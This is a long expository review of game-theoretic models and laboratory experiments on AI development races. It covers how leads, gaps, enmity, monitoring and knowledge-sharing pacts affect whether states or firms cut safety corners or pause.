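At enmity 0.6, the risk falls from 34 to 5 percent when the laggard catches up. The laggard can then deploy the basic version with a 2 percent chance of disaster per attempt instead of 20 percent. It no longer has to choose between deploying recklessly and probably losing, and the leader no longer has to act first to prevent a reckless deployment. At enmity 0.8, evenly matched rivals both want to win badly enough to use the powerful version, so catching up reduces the risk much less.

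The laggard also has to be capable enough for the gamble to be worthwhile. Suppose the basic version is weaker, giving the laggard only a 5 percent chance of victory per attempt and the same 20 percent chance of disaster. The leader wins with it 23 percent of the time and still causes a disaster 2 percent of the time. At enmity 0.6 the laggard now waits, and the total risk is 8 percent. If it catches up, both states prefer the powerful version and the risk rises to 31 percent. Catching up can therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on what the laggard could have done while behind.

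*Safety Not Guaranteed* gives a general condition for when a gap is more dangerous than a tie. It applies when the partial risk is low, the full risk is moderate, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. The condition depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that one attempt with the basic version ends the race. If this product is above a certain threshold, a gap is more dangerous. If it is between twice the partial risk and that threshold, a tie is more dangerous. If it is at or below twice the partial risk, both states wait until the technology is safe. In the first example, where the basic version ends the race 40 percent of the time and the partial risk is 2 percent, both wait when enmity is 0.1 or less.

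These results describe the least dangerous equilibrium. When there are several, real rivals could settle on a more dangerous one, for example because each expects the other to be reckless.

### Near and distant laggards

In this model, the most dangerous developer among those behind is one close enough to have a real chance but too far back to win safely. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe compare it to a runner who can win only by taking a shortcut. A runner who is far behind accepts defeat, while one who is level with the leader can hope to win without cheating.

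Other countries could therefore reduce the risk in opposite ways, either by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Either policy could backfire if it went only part of the way, since helping a distant laggard or weakening a level rival may leave it only slightly behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn against treating either policy as the best choice and suggest that reducing enmity may be more effective. In their model, lower enmity never increases the minimum risk.

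Leaks and espionage may lower the risk if they let a developer that is close behind catch up with the leader, but they can also give one that is far behind just enough knowledge to start gambling. A leader that expects to lose its advantage this way may also take more risks while it is still ahead.

The main results hold under several changes to the model. If a disaster harms only the state that causes it, a capable and hostile laggard still cuts corners on safety, but the leader no longer has to act early to protect itself from a disaster the laggard causes. If level 3 is as dangerous as the other levels, large gaps are still the most dangerous when enmity is high and the basic version is effective.

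A race among three states is safest with one leader and two laggards when enmity is fairly low or the basic version is weak. It is safest with all three level when enmity is high and the basic version works well. Between these conditions, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. In real races with more than two states, ties may be less safe than in the model, because each state has less hope of reaching a safe version first.

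### When safer technology leads to more risk

In the last-round example, a player who is 2 behind with enmity 0.5 gambles only if the chance of disaster is below 20 percent. If safety research lowers that chance from 25 to 15 percent, the player starts to gamble, and the total risk rises from zero to 15 percent.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe call this risk compensation, meaning that people take an action more often once it becomes less dangerous. It differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risks because someone else will bear the harm.

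The effect can be large in the model. In one example, enmity is 0.3, the partial risk is fixed at 5 percent, and safety research changes only the full risk. If the full risk is below about 17 percent, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits and the leader uses a safer version, whereas level rivals would both use the most powerful version. Above about 20 percent, the leader also waits, and level rivals use the safer version.

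The leader stops deploying at the 20 percent mark even though its own version is no more dangerous than before. It expects the laggard to be careful after catching up, so it has less to fear from waiting.

In this example, the total risk is about 4 percent when the full risk is 25 percent and about 16 percent when the full risk is 15 percent, so making the powerful version safer roughly quadruples the total risk. Even if researchers reduced the full risk to 5 percent, the total would be about 5 percent, still slightly higher than when both states were too afraid to use the powerful version.

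In Gan's model of level labs, by contrast, faster research cancels only part of the benefit of larger safety budgets. The labs are already racing hard, so better safety cannot lead them to abandon restraint. The same reasoning explains why enmity matters in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Hostile states are more likely to be using the powerful version already, in which case any improvement in its safety reduces the total risk. When enmity is low, a small improvement is more likely to lead cautious states to deploy it.

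Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the danger substantially. They also suggest working to make a less powerful version safer, which would give states an alternative to the dangerous one. Both suggestions depend on knowing whether fear of a disaster is holding developers back. If it is not, withholding the results leaves everyone less safe for no benefit.

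### Why the one-shot contests point to ties

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger is greatest when developers can see that they are tied. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the developer that is behind does not become steadily more reckless as the gap widens. Several assumptions explain why *Safety Not Guaranteed* can reach the opposite conclusion about ties.

One difference between the models is the size of the smallest possible cut in safety. Evenly matched teams in the 2013 model can undercut each other by tiny amounts, but evenly matched states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* have to switch to a whole new version to gain the first attempt. In the first example, switching raises the disaster rate of the races they end from 5 to 31 percent, which deters them at enmity 0.6 but not at 0.8. AI developers are closer to the 2013 model if they can trim their testing by a day at a time, and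 closer to *Safety Not Guaranteed* if their main choice is whether to release a new kind of system at all.

The models also differ on whether a laggard can win. In the 2013 model with public information, the laggard always loses, so its recklessness cannot cause a disaster. A laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can win in any period in which the leader has not ended the race. This assumption fits a contest in which even an adequate system brings a decisive advantage if it is used first. It fits less well when developers compete to make the best product, because customers could ignore the laggard's system.

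Knowledge also plays a different role in the two models. In the 2013 model, a highly capable team is just as dangerous as a weak one if neither takes precautions. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that learns more can deploy the same version more safely, so catching up directly reduces the danger. An AI developer that caught up by copying a rival's model might gain the capability without the understanding, which would reduce this benefit.

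The states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can also wait, whereas teams in a one-shot contest must compete immediately with the capability they have. Evenly matched states with low enmity wait until the technology is safe. Waiting becomes less attractive if a rival may deploy first.

How a race ends may matter as much as any of these differences. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggest that if a race ended when the follower gave up, developers would cut the most corners near the gap at which it would do so, where a small change in position would decide whether the race continued. Liu's model has this kind of ending. In it, the follower gambles right up to the point of giving up, and the leader may start gambling shortly before that point to push the follower out.

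## When a leader would slow down or pause

In most of the models so far, a developer chooses its safety level once or decides when to deploy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any moment and see each other's changes, so a firm can slow down, watch how its rival responds and speed up again. By their formulas, a larger lead often makes the leader less willing to slow down. In the 2013 result, by contrast, a leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so it rises with the lead.

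### Racing and pacing

The safety threshold in this model advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below the firms' top speed of 1, and the shared hazard begins when the more capable firm passes it. Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profit at the rate

e^(α*A* − β*B*).

α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's progress. Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

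This illustration takes α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2 from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples and adds a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is ten years, a firm at full speed adds 20 percentage points a year to its own profit growth and subtracts 10 points from its rival's. The discount rate is then 30 percent a year and the hazard is 9 percent a year. None of these numbers is an estimate for real firms.

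Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader does whatever is best for it given that the follower is racing. Under pacing, firms that are level race until they reach the safety threshold and then advance with it. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them. If they are far above it, they keep racing because the wait would be too long to be worthwhile. With the numbers above, level firms pause only if they are less than about seven and a half months of full-speed development above the threshold.

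Slowing from full speed to the speed of the threshold costs a firm (1 − *g*)α in profit growth. If its rival also slows, the firm recovers (1 − *g*)β, so the net cost is (1 − *g*)(α − β). Fudenberg and Koh show that these two costs divide the possible hazards into three regions.

| Hazard above the threshold | In the example | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
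| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 10% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 10% a year | Pacing only |

If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising hazard.

Below the lower cutoff, two firms that are level would rather race than pace, even if they could sign a binding agreement. Between the cutoffs, both would rather pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does best to race too. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

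Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because a firm gives up less speed by keeping to the threshold. With a hazard of 7 percent a year, only racing is an equilibrium if safety advances at a quarter of the firms' top speed. Racing and pacing are both equilibria if it advances at half their top speed, and only pacing is at three quarters. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises as firms get further above the threshold, because patient firms give more weight to the greater future danger.

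### How large a lead the leader will give up

Suppose the leader is exactly on the threshold and the hazard above it is 9 percent a year. If the leader races forever, its profit grows at rate α − β = 1. Racing is then worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345 per unit of its current profit.

If it slows down to the speed of the threshold, it avoids the hazard. But its own slower progress now only offsets the damage from the follower's, so its profit stops growing. The follower closes the gap at a speed of 1/2, which takes 2*G* units of time for a gap of *G*. Once the firms are level they both pace, and their profits grow again at a rate of 0.5. From then on, pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 per unit of current profit. Slowing down is therefore worth

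(1 − e^(−6*G*))/3 + 0.4e^(−6*G*) = 1/3 + (1/15)e^(−6*G*).

The leader gets the benefit of joint pacing only after the follower has caught up, and a larger lead means a longer wait.

| Lead, in years of full-speed development | Value of slowing down | Value of racing | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.370 | 0.345 | Slows down |
| 2 | 0.353 | 0.345 | Slows down |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.345 | Races |
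| 5 | 0.337 | 0.345 | Races |

The leader slows down only if *G* is below about 0.29, which is a lead of 2.9 years. This limit follows from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, though they do not state it. It agrees with their proof that widening the gap never makes a racing leader slow down.

The limit depends heavily on the hazard. By the same calculation, it is about five months at a hazard of 6 percent a year, one year at 7 percent and 1.7 years at 8 percent. At 10 percent or more, a leader on the threshold slows down however large its lead, because profits that never grow again are worth at least as much as growing profits that carry that much danger. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this case with a phase diagram of what the leader does at each gap and each distance above safety. The effective hazard in the diagram is just above the upper cutoff, and a leader on the threshold paces at every gap.

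A leader that has already passed the threshold has less reason to pause, since it would face the hazard as well as lose growth while it waited. With a hazard of 9 percent, a leader three months past the threshold pauses only if its lead is less than about a year. A leader six months past it pauses only if its lead is less than about three months. If the hazard starts at zero and rises gradually, a leader slightly past the threshold may race a little further before it pauses.

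To slow down, the leader also has to expect its rival to pace after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader with a one-year lead that slows down for the two years its rival needs to draw level. If the rival then keeps racing, the slowdown is worth 0.340, slightly less than racing from the start. If both firms pace from then on, it is worth 0.370.

### Why a lead had the opposite effect in the one-shot contests

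In the 2013 model, the winner's prize is the same whether it wins by a little or a lot, so the leader can use any part of its lead that it doesn't need for winning to take precautions, without losing any of the prize. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, and the lead itself brings in money. A leader 2.9 years ahead earns about 34 percent more than it would if its rival were level with it, and it gradually loses that extra income when it slows down.

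The 2013 model's assumption fits a race between states for a single decisive advantage. A model with continuous profits better fits companies that sell AI services every month and lose customers when a rival catches up. A company that wants both the decisive advantage and the profits might slow down when its lead is safe and its revenue is secure, but neither model covers that case.

The second result also relies on profits that never level off. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each further step raises a leader's profit by the same percentage however far ahead it is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that compete for market share, where a firm with most of the market has little left to gain. In that model, a firm that stops can never start again. With one set of parameters, a firm whose rival never got started would stop at a capability of about 1.9, while two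 equally capable firms that can observe each other might go as far as 3.5. A lead makes a firm more cautious in this model because the firm has less to gain from another step, much as in the step-by-step innovation models.

A deal that kept the gap constant would remove the cost to the leader. If both firms paced under it, each would get 0.4 per unit of its current profit instead of 0.345, whatever the size of the lead. For level firms, Fudenberg and Koh prove that the threat of returning to a permanent race can sustain pacing whenever pacing is worth more than racing, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. Their payoff comparison gives the same result for unequal firms. But the follower would have to accept staying behind permanently, and the leader would have to be able to detect cheating by the follower.

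Firms can cooperate in ways that are unsafe. If they are patient enough (*r* plus the hazard is less than α), Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, because each has long periods with a valuable lead, but they go above the safety threshold to get that lead.

### A frontrunner and a laggard deciding whether to pause

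Roussel and colleagues' model of a moratorium on superintelligence again has one prize and one choice, whether to race or pause. Racing adds 0.15 points to a state's capability compared with pausing, and carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if that state wins.

Their formulas give the full range of leads at which a joint pause is stable. Let *q* be a state's chance of losing if both pause, and *C* the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning. When the winner takes everything and decisiveness is 10, a state facing a rival that pauses will pause too if

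*C* ≥ 5.18*q* − 1.

If the rival races, the state pauses only if

*C* ≥ 19.7*q* − 1.

As the gap grows, the leader's *q* falls and the laggard's rises, so the leader becomes more willing to pause and the laggard less willing.

| Lead | Stable outcome if *C* is 3 | Stable outcome if *C* is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both pause, or both race | Both pause, or both race |
| 0.1 | Both pause, or both race | Both pause |
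| 0.13 | Both race | Both pause |
| 0.2 | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |

With *C* at 3, a joint pause is possible only if the lead is below about 0.12, because the laggard will not join at larger leads. With *C* at 5, a joint pause is possible at any lead, and it is the only stable outcome when the lead is above about 0.08. Above that level, the leader pauses without waiting for the laggard. The laggard then pauses too, because it no longer fears losing to a racing rival and has too much to lose from a catastrophe to race while the leader is paused.

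Once *C* exceeds about 4.2, even a laggard with no hope of winning safely prefers to pause alongside the leader. This threshold is lower when luck matters more in the race or when there is less enmity. It falls to about 2.5 if decisiveness is 5 instead of 10, and to about 2.6 if enmity is 0.7 instead of 1.

Roussel and colleagues read expert warnings, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes since 2023 as signs that states increasingly fear losing control of AI. They may well be right, but this evidence doesn't show whether a government would put the harm at three times the value of winning or at five. They acknowledge that their one-shot model leaves out the time a pause takes. In the model, a leader that pauses loses some of its chance of winning but no income, which is why a lead has the same effect as in the 2013 model.

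### Progress that rivals cannot see

All the pauses described so far rely on each side seeing what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh allow for models that firms keep in-house by adding a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the new capability earns nothing, poses no danger and stays hidden from the rival.

Suppose two tied firms both hold their speed to a fraction *g* of full speed, and each will race permanently once it sees that the other has sped up. A firm that secretly goes to full speed gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival finds out, where *L* is the detection lag. The rival can then race, but since neither firm can exceed full speed, it never closes the gap. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more profitable.

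When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is below a certain limit, at least when the hazard's maximum is below the upper cutoff. With the numbers used above, their formula gives a limit of about 6.1 years at a hazard of 9 percent a year, 2.0 years at 7 percent and two months at 5.2 percent. Pacing can survive any lag above the upper cutoff, and can't survive at all below the lower one.

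Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten or remove the lag before rivals see that progress. Openness between close rivals helps here because each firm can respond to the other's restraint by holding back too, though openness could be harmful in the one-shot contests.

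In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm that wants to stop but whose rival takes time to notice. During the delay, the firm loses ground while the danger continues. When detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, even though both would have stopped in time if each could have seen what the other was doing. When detection is faster, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they go past the point where they would otherwise have stopped. The faster the detection, the smaller this overshoot.

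Whether a firm stops also depends on how much it trusts its rival. Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that would both prefer to stop immediately if both were rational, but each thinks the other might be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Somewhat faster detection can then do harm, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

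### How long a lead protects a pause

A leader that considers pausing will want to know how long it has before its rival catches up. The answer may be longer than the lead itself. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, with a follower six months behind that makes progress both by its own research and by copying the leader. When the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy. If *u* is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research at that moment, and both countries had been moving at the same steady speed, the catch-up time is longer than the lead by a factor of

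(1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

With almost no copying, a six-month lead lasts six months. It lasts about eight months if copying and research contribute equally to the follower's progress, and about twelve if copying contributes four fifths. Gan takes the six- and twelve-month figures from the AI Futures Project's judgments and infers the amount of copying from them, so the twelve-month figure is an assumption.

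In Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for twelve months and continues its safety research, the risk falls to 29 percent, close to the 27 percent from a joint pause of the same length. In Gan's earlier model, one of three evenly matched labs could achieve much less by holding back. A leader pausing alone loses its lead after twelve months, but a joint pause can continue, and a 24-month one lowers the risk to 7 percent. All these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff. If the second country's development remains dangerous after that, the risk is 79 percent even with a 24-month joint pause.

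These are the risks that would follow from a pause, and a country may still prefer not to pause. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it secretly advances and gets away with it, and 0.6 if its rival does. Without monitoring, both countries race. With monitoring, a country that the other catches in time falls back to the racing payoff of 1.0. Catching a cheat only 32 percent of the time is enough to deter it, because

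0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5,

which is what it would get by complying. But a cheat that is not deterred would still succeed about two times in three.

Monitoring has to find a secret advance before the follower overtakes the leader. The time a cheating follower would need to overtake shrinks during the pause, even though the gap in capability does not, because both countries' stocks of chips keep growing. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. The shorter this time, the more monitoring the countries need. In Gan's example, they stop being willing to pay for it once the time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9 of the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause.

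A strong follower makes an agreement like Gan's harder to keep, because the follower is supposed to stay behind but could catch up quickly. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a close follower makes the leader more willing to slow down, because the follower is supposed to catch up and the two firms then pace together.

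Gan's result also depends on the assumption that a country could do something decisive with a temporary lead before the takeoff is complete. In the same scenario, a follower that cheated from the start of a 36-month pause would overtake the waiting leader, but the leader would still complete the takeoff first, in month 39.6, because its own research is much faster.

### Sharing knowledge in exchange for restraint

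A leader could also offer to share technology with the laggard if it stays out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study such a pact between two states, modelled on the exchange of civilian nuclear technology for a promise not to build weapons. The laggard does no research, and each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays constant. If either side breaks the pact, the race resumes.

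Each discovery brings continuing benefits, and any discovery might turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. Research also carries a risk of accidents that harm both states. If the leader does all the research and shares its discoveries, the laggard gains knowledge without doing research and the leader is certain to win. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one state is doing research and the knowledge it shares has already been tested.

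Whether the rivals accept a deal depends on the gap between them. A leader that is far ahead will probably win anyway, so it has little reason to share, while a laggard that is close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. *The IAEA Solution* concludes that when the stakes are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

In one numerical example, Stafford and Trager measure the gap between leader and laggard in discoveries. Research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery in each period, one discovery in ten leads to transformative AI, and the loss from losing the race is four times the gain from winning it. The pact works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The laggard refuses if it is one discovery behind, and the leader refuses if the gap is three or more. If the loss is only as large as the gain, the pact fails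 at every gap, because the laggard would always accept but the leader has too little to fear from a race. Higher stakes can therefore make a bargain easier, because they give a leader more reason to bargain for safety with a rival that is further behind.

A large gap can also prevent a race. If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a laggard with no real chance of winning drops out on its own. If accidents would do enough harm, the leader will share knowledge with even a laggard that is very far behind to stop it from experimenting.

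Paying the laggard not to race is simpler than sharing knowledge with it, but payments can fail where sharing knowledge works. If the leader only pays, the gap keeps growing until the leader no longer has to fear a race and stops paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing again shortly before. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier point, so the deal never starts. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat.

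Stafford and Trager find cases in which the pact holds even though the leader can't observe whether the laggard is cheating by doing secret research, because such research is costly and an accident would reveal it. The pact can also hold when the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, if the leader shares knowledge on a fixed schedule.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons, then added guarantees of civilian technology after other countries objected. Several of those countries could have built a bomb within a decade, according to a 1958 US intelligence estimate. This fits the idea that a leader bargains with rivals that are fairly close. But Stafford and Trager acknowledge that some studies have found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were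 more likely to seek weapons. An AI leader that shared its older methods would run a similar risk.

The pact also restrains only the laggard, and the leader may not slow down even without competition. In the example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the hazard is 9 percent a year, a leader would still race after its rival had stopped for good, because slowing down would cut its annual profit growth by 10 percentage points.

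## Experiments with people and language models

The models so far assume that competitors work out their best choice and expect their rivals to do the same. Laboratory experiments can check whether people behave that way when they play for money. Most experiments measure how hard people compete when they are level, ahead or behind, and give them no choice about safety. Fernández Domingos and Han added that choice in their race experiment of July 2026, and a month later they and ten other researchers reported an experiment in which language models played the same game.

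### Effort in laboratory innovation races

*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) reports two laboratory experiments based on the step-by-step innovation model. Participants paid for research that could move their technology up one step. The researchers made competition stronger by lowering what two firms earned when their technology was level, as a higher Δ does in the one-step duopoly. Stronger competition led level firms to spend more on research and laggards to spend less, as the model predicts.

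The researchers set the strength of competition themselves, so the result is good evidence of cause and effect. In a real industry, strong competition and heavy research spending could both have another cause, such as a new technology. However, the participants could not cut safety to speed up their research, so the result supports the claim that level rivals work hard, but not the claim that this makes them dangerous.

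Experiments on races with a finish line have given less consistent results. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, level players made the most effort and players who started behind were less likely to win, as the theory predicts. But Zizzo found only limited support for Harris and Vickers' model. Level players invested more near the end of the race, but players in general invested more as they made progress, so being level may not have been the reason. The size of the gap mostly did not affect investment as the model predicts. A widening gap also did not turn the race into a near-monopoly, which should have happened if followers were losing heart.

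Other experiments let people choose how much to gamble. Nieken and Sliwka had pairs of players choose between a safe and a risky strategy, sometimes with one player already ahead. In theory, copying the follower's gamble protects a leader less when the two outcomes are independent, and the players mostly behaved accordingly. In a review of similar experiments, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the reward, although the details of the contest matter. A player whose gamble fails in these contests usually loses only money or position, so the results are evidence about unpredictable strategies, not dangerous ones.

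### The model behind the safety game

Fernández Domingos and Han's game comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which uses evolutionary game theory to model a population of developers that tend to copy the highest earners. Pairs of developers race through *W* rounds of work towards a large prize. A developer can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe, meaning it starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one and saves the cost of precautions. If it is unsafe throughout, it loses everything with probability *p*.

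Suppose the prize is close enough to matter much more than any income along the way. Two safe developers each expect half the prize after *W* rounds. Two unsafe developers need only *W*/*s* rounds, so they earn *s* times as much per round, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. Both are better off being safe when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safety may still fail to spread. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, a safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, again *s* times as fast and with probability 1 − *p*. Safe developers therefore earn more on average only when 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means

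*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When the risk is between them, the developers would all be better off working safely, but they end up working unsafely because they copy successful developers. When the risk is below 33 percent, unsafe development is the better outcome in the model, because the model includes only the developers' payoffs. Han and colleagues get the same thresholds when a setback harms every developer in the race, but they do not count harm to anyone else.

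With more developers in each race, there is a wider range of conditions in which safety is better but does not spread, because a single unsafe developer can beat any number of safe ones. When the prize is a long way off, income from each round matters more and safe developers do better. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) find less unsafe development when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few.

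None of the three strategies depends on who is ahead, so the model cannot show whether a lead makes a developer safer. The experiment can provide some evidence, because its players could see the gap and respond to it.

### How the safety game works

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Players could see both sides' progress, earnings, accumulated risk and previous move.

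The player with the most steps won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. In every round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore earned a player 1.4 more points per round, whatever the rival chose.

The drawback of choosing Unsafe was the risk of a setback that would make the winner lose everything it had earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a third of that risk. Players who tied for first also faced the risk, but losers did not.

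The next table applies these rules to a race of exactly nine rounds and gives the player's expected points.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, then Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
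| Safe once, then Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

One Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and it adds little risk. Evenly matched teams in the 2013 precipice model face the same temptation to undercut each other slightly. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that always playing Safe is never an equilibrium. When the maximum risk is 10 or 60 percent, players in equilibrium choose Unsafe in nearly every round. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to start with Safe and then copy each other, so both stay safe. One reason for the change, shown in the table's fifth row, is that a player facing a reckless rival at 90 percent does better to stay half a step behind and lose the race, because the winner will probably lose everything.

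### What the players did

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no difference. They also expected players' attitudes to risk to predict their choices. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70, but these picks did not predict how often the player chose Unsafe.

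The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that players had not behaved as expected. This group played Unsafe more often than each of the other groups, and the difference is statistically significant in direct comparisons but not in the regressions. The three groups took part at different times, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The regressions adjust for nationality, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

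The players were much less sensitive to risk than an evolutionary version of the game predicts. When simulated players reliably copy the most successful strategy, they choose Unsafe 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three risk levels. To fit the human data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make copying depend only weakly on earnings and have simulated players frequently change strategy at random.

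After their registered predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. Exploratory analyses like these are more likely to find patterns by chance than tests of registered predictions are. The researchers used logistic regressions, which estimate how each factor changes the odds of choosing Unsafe (the probability of Unsafe divided by the probability of Safe). A coefficient *b* multiplies the odds by e^*b*.

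The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In the fullest regression, its coefficient is 0.607 for a player who has just played Safe and is about level with the rival, so the odds of choosing Unsafe are 1.8 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after it chose Safe. That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also had 24 percent higher odds of choosing it later, though this result is not significant at the 5 percent level.

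The first of these findings is less certain under a different regression, which the researchers had planned in advance and which gives each pair of players its own baseline rate of Unsafe play. A rival's Unsafe move then multiplies the odds of playing Unsafe by only 1.3, and the result narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.057). The player's own last move becomes the strongest predictor, and players who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again. One possible reason for the difference is that some pairs contain two players who like Unsafe, so one player's move predicts the other's even if neither is reacting.

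### Whether being ahead made players safer

The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* provides mixed evidence for the title's claim. In the fullest regression, the effect of a lead depends on what both players did in the previous round.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 26% lower |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | 8% lower |
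| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | 19% higher |
| Both chose Unsafe | 23% higher |

After both players have chosen Safe, a player who is ahead is less likely to choose Unsafe, with a coefficient of −0.296 that just reaches significance (*p* = 0.048). Without the control for the player's first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (*p* = 0.113). The positive figures in the table come from a significant interaction of 0.466 between a player's lead and its own last Unsafe move (*p* = 0.011). Players who have just chosen Unsafe may therefore not become less likely to choose it again when they are ahead.

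In simpler regressions that estimate one average effect of position, each step ahead is associated with 7 to 11 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe, but neither estimate is statistically significant. On average, the leaders in this experiment were not clearly safer than the players behind them.

The rules of the game make these results hard to interpret. Every player moves at least one step per round, and an Unsafe move adds half a step, so a player can only be ahead by having chosen Unsafe more often than the rival. Winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, but the rules guarantee that winners will play it more often. Players cannot get ahead through better research or more computing power, which is how developers come to differ in capability in most AI race models.

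The comparison between leaders and laggards is also biased, because people who prefer Unsafe tend to get ahead and then keep choosing it, which makes leaders look less safe. A lead could make players somewhat more careful, with this selection hiding the effect. To test this, researchers would have to give some players a head start at random and also let them choose between safe and unsafe development.

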